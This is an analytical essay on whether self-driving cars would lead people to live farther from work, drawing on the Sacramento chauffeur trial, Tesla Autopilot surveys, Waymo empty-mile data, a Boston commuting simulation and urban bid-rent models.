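The chauffeur changed how some people commuted, but not where they lived or worked. Nine of the 43 households used public transport in ordinary weeks, mostly for work or for long trips such as Sacramento to San Francisco. The chauffeur replaced trips of both kinds, and public transport trips fell by 71%. Commuters often sent the chauffeur home after the morning drop-off because parking in downtown Sacramento was scarce and expensive.

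One commuter had a disability that ruled out driving, and travelled about 200 miles a week by public transport. With the chauffeur, this person's commute fell from an hour to half an hour, so they could live much farther away and still get to work in an hour. This is only one case, but it suggests how self-driving cars could open up outer suburbs to people who can't drive.

Sending the car home makes a long commute more expensive. In the rent-and-commute example, the outer home added $140 a month in running costs. If the car went home empty each morning and came back each evening, it would cover the extra distance four times a day instead of twice, and the added running cost would double to $280. For a commuter who values an hour in the car at $14, generalised cost would rise by $560, more than the $500 saved in rent. The 30% cut in the value of travel time would no longer justify moving,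 unless the commuter found cheap parking near the office.

*Estimating short-term travel demand models that incorporate personally owned autonomous vehicles* fitted models to the trips of 71 participants in the experiment and found that the mean value of travel time was 60% lower in the chauffeur weeks. With a cut of that size, the driver who now values travel time at $20 an hour would value it at $8 and would be $200 a month better off in the outer home. Everyone who now values an hour at between $18 and $45 would have reason to move, while a 30% cut would give a reason only to those between $18 and about $25.70.

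A fall of 60% is above the 5% to 55% range that the dissertation gives for earlier surveys, and far above the 5% from Sydney. It deserves attention because these people were making real trips. But the estimate comes from choices between the car and other ways of travelling, and the sample made only about 2% of its ordinary trips by public transport. A chauffeur also picks people up at the door and saves them having to park. If the model missed some of that convenience, it could show up as a lower value of time.

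The same models showed no significant change in people's daily activity patterns, when they travelled or how they weighed one destination against another, but with 71 people, moderate changes could have gone unnoticed. Outings grew longer because easier car travel brought more distant places within reach.

### Why a week cannot show a move

People won't move home for a chauffeur they have for only a week, because moving takes months and the benefit has to last long enough to repay the cost. A trial with 43 households is also too small to affect rents. Harb and colleagues did not study land use, although they think self-driving cars could encourage people to move to the suburbs.

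In the pilot's exit survey, two of the 13 participants (15%) expected to move house because of self-driving cars. That share is between the 11% in Georgia who would move farther away and the 33% in Dallas who would consider it, but the sample is too small for the figure to mean much.

A longer trial could follow people who were already looking for a home, but it would be expensive. The Sacramento experiment cost about $2,500 per household for each week of chauffeur service, so a full year would cost roughly $130,000 per household. Researchers would also need to promise the service before people chose where to live, and keep it going afterwards.

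Even as a measure of everyday travel, the 60% could be too high or too low. The households paid for fuel, tolls and parking, so their trips were not free. They did not pay for the driver, who cost the project $35 an hour, or for the higher price of a self-driving car. That price would not discourage an owner from making one more trip, but it would limit who bought the car. Households earning under $75,000 increased their mileage by 63%, and those earning over $150,000 by 36%. The first buyers could therefore increase their mileage by a smaller percentage than the sample average, although most of the high-income households were families, whose schedules left less room for extra travel.

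Novelty probably raised the figure. The retiree who more than quadrupled her mileage in the pilot said, "I had a chauffeur so I wanted to use it!", though she added that she had wanted to make some of those longer trips for a while. Of the nine Sacramento households with a second week, six drove less than in the first, two drove more and one hardly changed. Harb and colleagues attribute most of the difference to one-off events such as a trip to San Francisco. Excluding trips that began or ended outside the region lowers the overall increase from 60% to 44%.

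About a third of participants also said they had moved activities into the chauffeur week. This inflates the result twice, because it adds miles to that week and removes them from the comparison weeks. The researchers found no significant difference between the weeks before and after, but they would also find none if people had postponed some trips and brought others forward. Their comparison with each household's travel in a 2018 survey is more useful. It also showed no significant difference, though the sample may be too small to detect a moderate one.

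Some people used the car less because it came with a chauffeur. About half of participants said the chauffeur's presence made them or their passengers uncomfortable, and 70% thought they would have used a real self-driving car more. One participant cancelled a late-night trip to have the chauffeur early the next morning. Households also had to book the chauffeur's hours in advance, and two-thirds of participants said the trial was too short for them to settle into a routine.

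For these reasons, Harb and colleagues suggest that the 60% might be too low. That may be right for errands, which people felt awkward about giving to a human, but it is less convincing for the commute. In the Dutch survey of cars with work and leisure interiors, people minded travel time more in a self-driving car than in the same car with a chauffeur. A human driver whom passengers trust may give them more relief than a machine would, at least at first.

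The volunteers were also unusual. The researchers invited 862 households and recruited 50, seven of which dropped out because of the pandemic. About 88% of the participants had a degree, compared with 29% in the region, and two-thirds said they could hardly wait for self-driving cars. They may resemble early buyers, but they don't represent other people well.

### Tesla owners with Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot controls the car's speed and steering while the driver watches the road. It takes some of the effort out of driving but doesn't free the driver to sleep or work. People who buy it have it for years instead of a week.

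Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn (2021), in *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles*, estimated that Autopilot adds 4,884 miles a year to a Tesla owner's driving. They used survey answers from 724 Tesla owners in California, some with Autopilot and some without. The two groups may differ in age, income or where they live, which could skew a direct comparison, so the researchers used these and other traits to estimate each owner's probability of having Autopilot. They then matched each owner with the two most similar owners in the other group and compared their mileage.

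The 95% confidence interval for the 4,884-mile increase runs from 411 to 9,357 miles, so the effect could be small or very large. That estimate compares every Tesla owner having Autopilot with none having it. For the owners who did have it, the estimate is 4,680 miles, with an interval from 1,125 fewer miles to 10,485 more. This second estimate is closer to what most readers would assume the study measures, and it could be due to chance. A later journal article, *Estimating the travel demand impacts of semi automated vehicles*, gives estimates of the increase ranging from 4,059 to 4,971 miles.

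People who drive a lot may be more likely to buy partially automated cars. Axios' *How partially automated vehicles could lead to more driving* (2018) raised this possibility, and also suggested that more driving could make people more comfortable with Autopilot, rather than the reverse. Comparing Tesla owners with each other removes some of the problem, since they all bought the same make of electric car, and matching removes more. But matching can't correct for plans that the survey did not record. If two owners have the same age, income and commute, but only one plans to drive to Oregon every month, that owner has a better reason to want Autopilot.

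Owners' accounts suggest that driver assistance has some effect on how much they travel. About 36% of Autopilot users said that it had led them to make more long-distance trips, while 10% reported more local travel. These answers depend on people remembering how they travelled before and knowing why it changed. Users with longer commutes were no more likely than others to report extra long-distance travel, and those with stressful commutes were less likely to.

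Commuting does not seem to explain the extra miles. Before any matching, owners with Autopilot had slightly shorter commutes on average than owners without it. To add 4,884 miles a year by commuting alone, a person working five days a week for 48 weeks would have to live about ten miles farther from work.

This comparison gives no sign that Autopilot had led people to live farther from work, but it is weak evidence. Some owners may not have had their cars for long, and a single survey can't show whether anyone had moved. The mileage estimate can't detect such an effect either, because Hardman and colleagues matched owners on commuting distance and type of neighbourhood. If Autopilot had led someone to move ten miles farther out, the method would have compared that person with others who already lived there, leaving out the extra commuting.

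The survey is also out of date. Tesla's supervised system does much more of the driving than the Autopilot of those years. By February 2026, it had over a million users and had covered more than 8.2 billion miles, according to The Driven's *Tesla cars with FSD Supervised have officially driven 13 billion kilometres* (2026). With that many users, researchers could do a far better study by comparing owners' addresses and odometer readings before and after they got the system, and checking whether they moved farther out than similar owners without it.

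### Robotaxi trips and empty miles

Robotaxis are the only cars now carrying large numbers of passengers with no driver, but people use them mainly for short trips. Waymo rides in California averaged about 3.4 miles between August 2023 and December 2025, calculated from Abdelhalim's totals. The average was still about 3.5 miles at the end of 2025, after Waymo had expanded into suburbs and begun freeway rides.

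A few thousand commuters making 20-mile trips could have little effect on an average over nearly 14 million rides. But the state totals make it unlikely that long commutes are a large part of the business.

Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars drove about 46% of their 86 million miles in California without passengers, while waiting for a request, repositioning or driving to a pick-up. The share was 64% in the first month of commercial service. It has stayed between about 43% and 45% since the middle of 2025, although the number of trips has kept growing. By the end of 2025, the average wait between passenger trips was about 18 minutes.

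Whether this is worse than ordinary ride-hailing depends on the ride-hailing figures used. According to a Hunter College report described by Streetsblog NYC (2026), a Waymo in California drives 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, while Uber and Lyft cars in New York drive 0.49. Waymo therefore drives 1.71 miles per passenger mile, 14.8% more than the 1.49 for Uber and Lyft. But New York is an unusually easy place to find the next passenger. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that more than 40% of ride-hailing miles are empty, which is close to Waymo's recent figure. The traffic that robotaxis add also depends on how many existing taxi trips they replace (Streetsblog SF, 2026).

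Empty running would be a particular problem in an outer suburb, where most commuters travel in the same direction in the morning. A robotaxi that takes one person to the office may have to drive back empty to fetch the next, and the operator has to recover the cost of the empty trip.

At ordinary ride-hailing fares, which Motional and Uber charge in Las Vegas, a long daily commute would probably cost more than it saves in rent. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the 20 extra hours a month in the rent-and-commute example would add 600 miles. Those miles would cost $900 at $1.50 a mile, the fare the Texas survey quoted for a shared fleet. The commuter would lose $400 a month by moving to the outer home, even if they didn't mind the time in the car. A commuter who counts each hour in the car as a $14 loss would break even at a fare of about 37 cents a mile.

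## Greater Boston: predicting homes, commutes and traffic from present choices

Researchers can use the homes and commutes people have already chosen to estimate how much they mind paying, driving, sitting on a train and changing trains. They can then use those estimates to predict how people would respond to a self-driving car, which they can't yet buy. This avoids two limits of other methods: a week-long trial with a chauffeur is too short for anyone to move home, and survey respondents don't have to act on what they say about moving.

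Imke Reimers and Benjamin Shiller (2025) applied this method to Greater Boston in *Will New Driving Technologies Change the Value of Public Transportation Investments?* Shiller took up the question because of a Massachusetts law on housing near public transport. In the simulation, commuters drove 30% to 40% more miles, and public transport lost a little over 10% of its use and revenue. Miller (2026) interviewed Shiller about the results in *Forty Per Cent More Driving*.

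Simple arithmetic suggests that most of the extra miles come from people living farther from work, and few from train riders switching to cars. But a reader's description of one of the paper's charts contradicts this. The size of the increase in miles also depends on an optimistic assumption about how restful self-driving cars would be.

### Building a new car from old preferences

The method treats a way of travelling as a bundle of features. In its simplest form, the burden of a trip is

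burden = price + *d* × hours driving + *p* × hours sitting passively + *c* × transfers

where *d*, *p* and *c* convert each feature into dollars. The researcher looks for the values that best explain what people do now. If many commuters drive when the train is slightly faster and cheaper but needs a transfer, *c* must be large.

This requires the price and duration of both the journeys people made and those they did not. *Who Benefits from Faster Public Transit?* (2021) uses a similar method for 49 large American cities, and its author used the web to collect travel times for millions of alternative trips. The model also includes where people live, because train riders may have chosen a home near a good line. Richer riders were especially likely to have chosen the fastest routes.

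The researcher can then use these values to describe a self-driving car. It follows the same route as an ordinary car and needs no transfers, but its passenger sits passively, so each hour counts at *p* instead of *d*. Reimers and Shiller added such a car to their model and let the people in it choose again.

Those choices put more cars on the road, which slows everyone down. Shiller estimated how traffic affects travel times in a series of rings around Boston, so the model could recalculate speeds. The new speeds change people's choices, which change the speeds again, and the calculation repeats until the choices and speeds are consistent.

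In an invented example, 100 commuters in a suburb all own cars and can drive downtown or take the train. They would pay $20 to avoid an hour of driving, $14 to avoid an hour of riding as a passenger and $3 to avoid a transfer. The drive takes 40 minutes and costs $8, for a total burden of $21.33. The train takes 50 minutes with one transfer and a $6 fare, for a total burden of $20.67. A logit model in which each dollar has a weight of 0.2 predicts that 47 will drive and 53 will take the train.

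If every car can now drive itself, the burden of going by car drops to $17.33. Suppose also that each additional car commuter adds half a minute to everyone's drive:

| Round | Drive people expect | People going by car | Drive that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-driving cars | 40 min | 47 | 40 min |
| First | 40 min | 66 | 50 min |
| Second | 50 min | 55 | 44 min |
| Third | 44 min | 61 | 47 min |
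| Fourth | 47 min | 58 | 46 min |
| Settled | 46 min | 59 | 46 min |

Nineteen people would switch to a car if traffic stayed the same, but only about 12 would once the roads slow down. In Miller's interview, Shiller explains Boston's modest loss of transit riders the same way, saying that time in the car becomes easier to bear but the trip takes longer.

The result depends on the train having its own track. If the 53 people had taken a bus on the same road, the bus would have been delayed by as many minutes as the cars, and 66 people would still have gone by car. Shiller treated public transport as a single category and had mainly commuter rail and the subway in mind. The loss of a little over 10% could therefore be about right for trains and too low for buses.

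Adding an option can also distort a logit model's predictions. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take the train, and a researcher adds a self-driving car identical to the ordinary car. A simple logit assigns a third of commuters to each option, so the predicted share travelling by car rises from half to two-thirds even though nothing has improved. The example above avoids this by replacing the ordinary car. Miller similarly describes the Boston simulation as a world where every car has gained a button that makes it drive itself.

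### Did people switch, or did they move?

Shiller told Miller that people drove a little more and also moved farther from work. He did not say how much of the 30% to 40% came from each, but the loss of transit riders limits how much of it switching from transit can explain.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 commuters drive, 14 take public transport and the rest walk, cycle or work at home. If public transport loses 11% of its riders and they all start driving, there are about 1.5 more drivers, an increase of 1.9%. For total mileage to rise by 30%, the average drive must then be 28% longer. The conclusion hardly depends on the starting shares:

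| Drive now | Take public transport now | More drivers | Longer average drive, if mileage rises 30% | Longer average drive, if mileage rises 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 0.6% | 29% | 39% |
| 80% | 14% | 1.9% | 28% | 37% |
| 60% | 30% | 5.5% | 23% | 33% |

Former train riders may have unusually long commutes, but even if theirs were twice as long as the average driver's, they would add only about 4% to the mileage in the middle row. Most of the increase must come from people living farther from their jobs, unless large numbers of people who now walk, cycle or share a car also switch.

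A reader who commented on the interview in the newsletter Changing Lanes says one of the paper's charts shows driving up 40% and public transport down by less than 5%, with no change in where people live. The reader asks where the new drivers come from.

The objection is sound. If homes and workplaces stay put, and the extra miles come only from former transit riders, the miles that cars gain must be the miles that public transport loses. Writing *D* for present commuting miles by car and *T* for present miles by public transport,

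0.40 × D = 0.05 × T, so T = 8 × D

For the chart to be correct as read, public transport would have to carry eight times as many commuting miles as cars. That could be true of a few blocks beside a downtown station, but not of Greater Boston. The chart might cover a small area, or the reader may have misread what it measures, which the reader also considered. The reader says that in a similar chart in the appendix, the gain in driving matches the loss in transit, as it should.

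If driving really rises by 40% while everyone keeps their current home, the headline result is no evidence that self-driving cars make people move. If the chart measures something else, the result is consistent with Shiller's own account, and moving accounts for the larger part of the increase. Simulating the whole region twice, once with homes held fixed and once with people free to move, would separate the effect of moving from the effect of driving more from the same home.

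The same reader objects that the paper puts public transport's share of American commutes at 14%, when the usual figure is about 5%, and that the shares for all modes add up to 107%. If the source counts people who drive to a station and then take a train under both modes, that could explain the excess. With a lower transit share, switching would account for even less of the mileage, as the table shows.

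### What happens to rents?

In the Boston simulation, the average drive gets 28% to 37% longer, well above the upper limit of 18% that the Dallas answers support. The Boston figure is in miles and the Dallas one is in minutes. The gap would be even wider if both were in minutes, because Boston's roads get slower in the simulation.

Part of the difference may come from housing. When Shiller explained to Miller how the simulation reaches a balance, he described travel times adjusting to people's choices. He did not mention rents adjusting or builders putting up homes where people want to move, both of which could change the result considerably.

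In the rent-and-commute example, a 30% cut in the value of travel time left the driver $80 a month better off in the outer home. That gain would disappear if rent rose by $40 in the outer suburb and fell by $40 close to work. In a simulation that holds rents at today's level, everyone still gets the full $500 saving, so the simulation overestimates how many people move.

Builders can restore some of that saving by adding homes at the edge of the region. If towns there refuse permission, a household can move there only when another leaves or the homes become more crowded. Average commutes could still grow, because people can swap places. For example, a nurse at a suburban hospital and a lawyer at a downtown office might each live next to work. If they prefer each other's neighbourhoods and swap homes, both will have long commutes, even though no new homes have been built.

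A rise in commuting mileage does not measure sprawl, even if people moving house caused all of it. To forecast sprawl, the Boston model would also need the number of homes in each ring around the city and how many more builders would build as prices rose.

The simulation also compares two settled states of the region without giving the time between them. The change could take many years, given how large a saving Swiss households wanted before they would move.

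### Is the car as restful as a train?

Reimers and Shiller assumed that people would mind an hour in a self-driving car as much as an hour on the train or subway. This is less cautious than it sounds, because it implies that people would mind riding in a self-driving car a good deal less than driving. In Sydney, people would pay 25% less to avoid an hour on public transport than to avoid an hour of driving, but only 5% less to avoid an hour in a self-driving car.

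With a 25% cut, a commuter could spend a third longer in the car and be no worse off, ignoring running costs. With a 5% cut, they could spend about 5% longer. Because traffic also becomes slower in the Boston simulation, a reduction as small as Sydney's would leave little reason to move farther out.

The evidence behind the assumption also has a gap, because present commuters drive in cars and sit passively on trains. The difference between *d* and *p* therefore includes both the effort of driving and every other difference between an hour in a car and an hour on a train, such as crowding, noise or a table to work at. *Automation and the Value of Time in Passenger Transport* similarly notes that how productively people use travel time depends on the kind of transport.

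People who like reading on trains are more likely to take them. If a model estimates the value of passive time mainly from those people and applies it to everyone, it will overestimate how much self-driving cars would ease the commute for drivers who have never wanted to read on the way to work. Letting tastes differ between people, as the mixed logit model in Sydney did, can reduce this overestimate.

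Riding in an ordinary taxi or ride-hailing car is a closer match to riding in a self-driving car. *Would Being Driven by Others Affect the Value of Travel Time?* (2019) reports an experiment in which people chose between driving their own car and taking a ride-hailing service. Both options involve travelling by car, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the burden of driving. However, ride-hailing passengers are driven by a stranger, which some dislike and others may find reassuring.

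Shiller now thinks the assumption was too pessimistic about the car. He told Miller that people could have private conversations or even shave in their own vehicle, which they can't comfortably do on a train. Miller agrees and adds that the owner controls the temperature and the music. If they are right, the model underestimates how much people would drive.

But part of Shiller's reason suggests that self-driving cars may add less benefit. He changed his mind after getting Google's Gemini assistant in his present car, where he can talk to it and have it look up emails while he drives. He says this has made driving much less of a pain. If so, drivers can get some of the relief without a self-driving car, and would gain less by switching to one. Suppose a driver would once have paid $20 to avoid an hour of driving, but would pay only $17 with the assistant. A self-driving car that lowers the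 figure to $14 then gains that driver only $3 an hour.

### More room on the road

Shiller assumed in the simulation that self-driving cars would take up as much road as cars driven by people, but knew of research suggesting that self-driving cars could use roads more efficiently. Another commenter in Changing Lanes thinks they could at least double the capacity of freeways by leaving smaller gaps.

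In the example with 100 commuters, halving the delay that each additional car causes raises the number going by car from 59 to 62. A real doubling of capacity would have a larger effect because it would also speed up existing traffic. Public transport would lose more riders, and distant homes would be easier to reach. But Singleton's doubt applies here too, because driving gently enough for passengers to read may reduce the gain in capacity.

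Cities could also reuse kerb space now taken up by parking. World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles Will Clog City Centres unless Lawmakers Step Up* (2018) summarises an earlier Boston study, which estimated that turning on-street parking into pick-up areas, transit lanes or driving lanes could cut travel times by 10%. Self-driving cars would not bring this gain unless the city converted the parking.

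### How much faster would the trains have to be?

Shiller found that even a small increase in the speed of public transport could recover all the revenue lost to self-driving cars. The reader who questioned the chart says that the improvements the paper calls modest include a 40% cut in travel time. Few transit agencies would consider that modest, since it would shorten a 50-minute trip to 30 minutes, making travel 67% faster overall. If ten of the 50 minutes are walking and waiting, the train would have to go twice as fast, covering its part in 20 minutes instead of 40.

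Both descriptions could be true of different simulations, because the train speed needed depends heavily on the traffic. In the example, if all 53 riders went back to the train, the roads would return to their old speed. The train would then have to offset the full $4 of relief that the self-driving car gives on a 40-minute trip. At $14 an hour, the train journey would have to be 17 minutes shorter, a cut of 34%.

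Suppose instead that people from farther out fill the road, and the drive takes 52 minutes even with the 53 riders back on the train. Cutting the train journey by five minutes is then enough to bring those riders back. A small improvement can therefore restore train ridership if the roads stay badly congested, but that congestion is bad for everyone still using the roads.

### Owning the car or hailing it

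The simulation assumes that households own their self-driving cars. Shiller considered a shared fleet, but modeling one would have required guesses about fares and about how people respond to paying for each ride. He also thinks private ownership is more likely because suburban passengers would have to wait for a robotaxi, parents want to leave child seats in the car, and people who see a price before every trip are less willing to ride than people who have already paid for a car.

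He also argues that an operator that bought enough cars for the morning rush hour would have many of them idle for the rest of the day. His rough guess is that a Waymo costs $150,000. At that price, a car that carries commuters for two hours each working day and lasts five years costs $60 per hour of use, before electricity or cleaning. If the same car were used 12 hours a day all year, it would cost about $7 per hour.

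This argument weakens as the cars get cheaper. A $30,000 car, roughly the price of Tesla's Cybercab, would cost $12 an hour even if it were used for only those two hours. A household that buys a car just for commuting also pays for its idle time. Miller also mentions that robotaxis could handle the steady demand, with human drivers joining them at the busiest times.

An earlier forecast for the city, *Reshaping Urban Mobility with Autonomous Vehicles*, focused on shared vehicles. Its researchers ran a large choice survey in 2017 and predicted that on-demand rides, with or without a human driver, would make up nearly 30% of trips in Greater Boston and 40% within the city. They expected robotaxis and shared robo-shuttles to compete with public transport on price, especially over short distances.

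The two forecasts are compatible because they describe different cars and count different trips. A fleet that charges by the ride could take many short trips from the subway without giving anyone a reason to move 20 miles out. Each extra mile costs an owner 18 cents, according to the reader's account of Reimers and Shiller's paper, compared with the $1.50 that the Texas survey quoted for a shared fleet. A model is therefore most likely to predict that people will move away if it assumes private ownership.

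### The trips that the simulation leaves out

The 30% to 40% figure covers only travel to work. Shiller noted that it excludes midday trips and deliveries, which he expects to grow as self-driving trucks make shipping cheaper. The reader raises a more immediate omission, which is that a self-driving car need not park downtown. The paper concludes that doubling parking charges would reduce driving, but a commuter who lives 20 miles away could send the car home and call it back for $7.20 (40 empty miles at 18 cents a mile). That is less than a day's parking in many city centres, and the empty trips would double the car's mileage.

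Leaving out leisure trips could also affect the forecast of where people live. *Will New Transportation Technologies Increase Urban Density* explains that cheaper commuting always draws people outward in the classic model of a city, but that this can reverse when people choose how many trips to make. Suppose a trip into the centre becomes 20% cheaper and a household makes 30% more trips in response. Each mile it lives from the centre now adds 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times as much to its total travel cost as before, so living close by saves slightly more.

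The Boston simulation counts only commutes, so it misses some of the extra traffic and a reason some households would have for staying near the centre. If the ride improved, people might well go out to dinner or a concert 30% more often, though few would go to the office that much more often, and city centres have increasingly become places for entertainment.

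## Models of whole cities: when self-driving cars spread them out and when they do not

Economists and engineers have built models of whole cities in which rents adjust as households move. Some also model what happens to land now used for parking. An easier ride by itself spreads the model cities out. But people can also move inward if buildings replace downtown parking or if shared door-to-door cars replace buses. In some models, the outward and inward effects nearly cancel.

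### How rent falls with distance

In the simplest model, all the jobs are in the city centre, and identical households live around it and can move freely. If households were better off in one neighbourhood than another, people would move there and push up its rent until the advantage was gone. In the long run, every household is therefore equally well off wherever it lives.

Suppose a household *x* miles from the centre pays a monthly rent of *r* for each square foot of a home with *h* square feet, and its commute has a monthly generalised cost of *T*. If the household moves slightly farther out and keeps the same size of home, its rent bill must fall by exactly as much as its commuting cost rises. Writing *r′* and *T′* for the change per mile,

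h × r′ + T′ = 0, so r′ = −T′ / h

Rent per square foot falls with distance by the cost of commuting one more mile, divided by the amount of housing the household occupies. (The household might also choose a different size of home after moving, but for a very short move this makes no difference, because it already had the size it liked best.)

The driver in the rent-and-commute example values an hour of travel time at $20 and pays $7 an hour in running costs. At 30 miles an hour, living one mile farther out adds 40 miles of driving a month, which costs $36, so the monthly rent for a 1,000-square-foot home must fall by $36 with each mile. If a self-driving car lowers the value of travel time to $14 an hour, the extra mile costs $28 a month and the bid-rent curve becomes flatter.

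Take a city that reaches ten miles from its centre, where rent at the edge just covers the cost of construction and farmland:

| Monthly rent for 1,000 square feet | Now | Self-driving cars, same homes | Self-driving cars, 10% more space per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the centre | $1,360 | $1,280 | $1,267 |
| 5 miles out | $1,180 | $1,140 | $1,140 |
| 10 miles out | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,012 |
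| Edge of the city | 10 miles | 10 miles | 10.5 miles |

If homes stay the same size, every tenant gains $80 a month. A tenant at the centre pays $80 less in rent, a tenant at the edge saves $80 in generalised cost, and a tenant halfway saves $40 on each. Landlords at the centre lose $80 a month in rent. People who own and live in a home at the centre gain nothing, since they have no commute to improve and the fall in rent lowers the value of their home.

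The city doesn't grow in this case, because the same number of identical homes needs the same amount of land. It grows only when households respond to lower rents by taking more space. In the last column each household takes 10% more floor space and land, so the city covers 10% more ground. Rents then rise beyond about nine miles, and owners of farmland just outside the old edge can sell to builders.

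### Where the car goes during the day

In *Self-Driving Cars and the City*, Larson and Zhao (2017) applied the bid-rent condition to a model city based on Charlotte, Indianapolis, Kansas City and San Antonio. Its 450,000 households all drive to a downtown one mile in radius, where parking takes up a quarter of the land. Traffic slows as more cars use each ring of road, and builders put up taller buildings where land is expensive. The model city starts out unusually compact, covering 273 square miles compared with an average of 468 for the four real ones.

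In the present-day version of their model, Larson and Zhao treat an hour of commuting as a loss equal to half the hourly wage. They assume that a self-driving car lowers this to a fifth of the wage, a cut of 60%. If cars still park downtown, the city's land area grows by 33%. Land rent at the edge of downtown falls by 44%, but the rent for a home there falls by only 4%, because land is a small part of the cost of a home.

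The result reverses if the cars drive home empty after each drop-off, because the empty trips double the running costs. In the example above, the monthly cost of living one mile farther out rises from $28 to about $37, slightly more than the $36 it costs a driver today. The bid-rent curve is therefore steeper than it is today, even though the ride is more restful.

Sending the cars home also frees the downtown land they used for parking. In the model, the city shrinks by 12% if homes replace the parking and by 8% if businesses do. Businesses make better use of the land, because having more of it makes each worker more productive and raises wages by about 4%.

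Larson and Zhao assume that either every car goes home or none does, which is unlikely given their own cost figures. Parking downtown costs $1,200 a year in the model, and fuel and wear cost roughly 35 cents a mile. Over 250 working days, an empty round trip to a home seven miles away costs about $1,225 a year. The city's edge is about nine miles out, so many of the outer households would spend less by continuing to park downtown. Larson and Zhao acknowledge that the likely outcome is somewhere between their two extremes, which could mean anything from a slightly smaller city to a much larger one.

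*Self-driving cars will change cities* (Zakharenko, 2016) models a coastal city in which a self-driving car can park beside the office, in a separate parking zone or on a residential street. It bases the amount of parking on Denver, where a worker's workplace takes about 62 square metres of downtown land and their car another 31. Parking the cars elsewhere therefore makes room for 50% more jobs on the same land.

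The bid-rent condition also applies to firms. In Zakharenko's model, a firm one kilometre farther from the port pays $3.53 a day more per worker to ship its goods, but saves $1.14 in wages because its workers have a shorter commute. The net cost of $2.39 is spread over the 92 square metres each worker needs for workplace and parking, so daily rent falls by about 2.6 cents per square metre for each kilometre. Once cars drive themselves and park elsewhere, the net cost is $2.69 and the firm needs only 62 square metres per worker, so rent falls by 4.4 cents and firms compete much harder for the most central land.

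When self-driving cars cost no more to own than ordinary ones, rent at the very centre is 34% higher than before. Ten to sixteen kilometres out it is about 40% lower. The city covers 7% more land, and the average commute is 14% longer, partly because more people commute instead of living where they work. (Larson and Zhao describe Zakharenko's city as shrinking, which is a mistake.)

The two models differ on the size of the city mainly because the cars park in different places. About 97% of Zakharenko's cars wait in a belt just outside the main business district, so their empty trip is short and does not depend on where the owner lives. In Larson and Zhao's model the cars go home to park, so the empty trip is longer the farther the owner lives from the office, which discourages people from living far out. A city that allows cheap parking a few miles from downtown would therefore spread more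 than one where cars have to go home, although both would free the same downtown land.

Zakharenko leaves congestion out of his main model. The busiest roads would carry 28% more commuter traffic, and he relies on engineering research suggesting that self-driving cars could raise road capacity by 7% to 200%. If the increase were close to 7%, slower traffic would cancel some of the gain from living farther away.

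### Cheaper cars and shared fleets

Anything that makes a mile cheaper also makes an empty mile cheaper. Larson and Zhao therefore added electric cars, which save the average household $455 a year in fuel. They then tried parking every car at the edge of the city, and finally replaced private cars with a fleet of robotaxis. The changes below are relative to the present-day city:

| Scenario | City's land area | Land rent beside downtown | Energy use per household |
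|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving, park downtown | +33% | −44% | +1.8% |
| Self-driving, park at home, homes replace parking | −12% | +16% | +2.4% |
| Self-driving, park at home, businesses replace parking | −8% | +14% | +6.0% |
| Electric with human drivers | +13% | −18% | −1.1% |
| Electric self-driving, park at home, businesses replace parking | +12% | −20% | +3.9% |
| Electric self-driving, park at the city's edge | +196% | −89% | +14.6% |
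| Electric robotaxis | +45% | −43% | +3.5% |

Electric cars with human drivers spread the city by 13%, and electric cars that drive themselves and park at home spread it by 12%. Self-driving makes almost no difference to the city's size once the cars are electric, because the easier ride and the car's trip home to park offset each other.

Parking at the city's edge has an extreme effect on the city's size because every car drives the full distance to downtown and back twice a day, wherever its owner lives. Living farther out then adds to the owner's travel time but not to the expense of driving. Larson and Zhao write that the city nearly doubles in size, but by their own figures it nearly triples. They do not expect anyone to choose this arrangement, since households would be better off keeping the cars at home.

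Robotaxis avoid the trip home by picking up other passengers during the day. They also save households the cost of owning a car, and in the model, households spend part of that money on more space. The average home grows by almost 300 square feet, and the share of households in apartment buildings and other multi-unit housing drops from 31% to 11%. A saving that doesn't depend on distance can therefore still make a city spread out if it is large enough to change the homes people rent. If private self-driving cars cost thousands of dollars more than ordinary ones, that extra cost would have the opposite effect, but Larson and Zhao leave it out.

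Larson and Zhao get the 45% with a very low fare of 30.1 cents a mile plus 3.1 cents a minute, or about 36 cents a mile at 30 miles an hour. That is almost exactly the fare at which the commuter in the earlier example would break even by moving to the outer home. They assume a $30,000 car that serves passengers for 40 minutes of every hour, 16 hours a day, and they count no empty miles. If the fleet ran empty as often as Waymo's does in California, the fare would have to be about 60 cents a mile, and living far out would be much less attractive.

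Larson and Zhao conclude that self-driving cars would not save energy in any of their scenarios. Longer commutes are only part of the reason. With electric self-driving cars that park at home, households use slightly less energy for commuting than they do today, but more energy overall. About four-fifths of the increase comes from making the other things they buy, which they can afford because wages are higher and travel is cheaper.

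### Which cities gain people

The models of Larson and Zhao and of Zakharenko hold the city's population fixed, so they can't show people leaving one city for another. *Spatial effects of automated driving* (Gelauff, Ossokina and Teulings, 2017) uses a Dutch model that can, called LUCA. Workers in the model choose a home, a job and a way of commuting across about 3,000 postcode areas, with preferences estimated from the actual choices of 60,000 employees. When more people want to live in an area, its land price rises until demand matches the land available.

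In the model's most advanced scenario, the burden of an hour in a car falls by 20%. If nothing else changes, people move from the cities to smaller towns and the countryside. House prices fall in the cities and rise elsewhere. Landowners as a group lose about €0.4 billion a year, because city land is worth more to begin with.

The second change replaces buses, trams and some metros with small self-driving taxis, many of them shared. Passengers no longer walk to a stop or wait, and the ride takes 20% longer than a direct car trip. On its own, this change draws people into the cities, where public transport is already better and improves more. Prices rise in the cities and fall in rural areas, and landowners gain about €0.4 billion a year.

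With both changes together, Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague, Utrecht and the surrounding urban region gain people, while more isolated cities and the edges of the country lose them. None of the study's five types of region grows or shrinks by more than about 3%, and the effect on landowners almost disappears. In official Dutch scenarios for 2012 to 2050, regional populations change by anywhere from −10% to +30% for other reasons.

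The distance between home and work changes much more, growing by 16% with easier car travel alone, 15% with the shared taxis alone and 26% with both. The shared taxis lengthen commutes even though they concentrate the population, because people travel farther within the urban areas.

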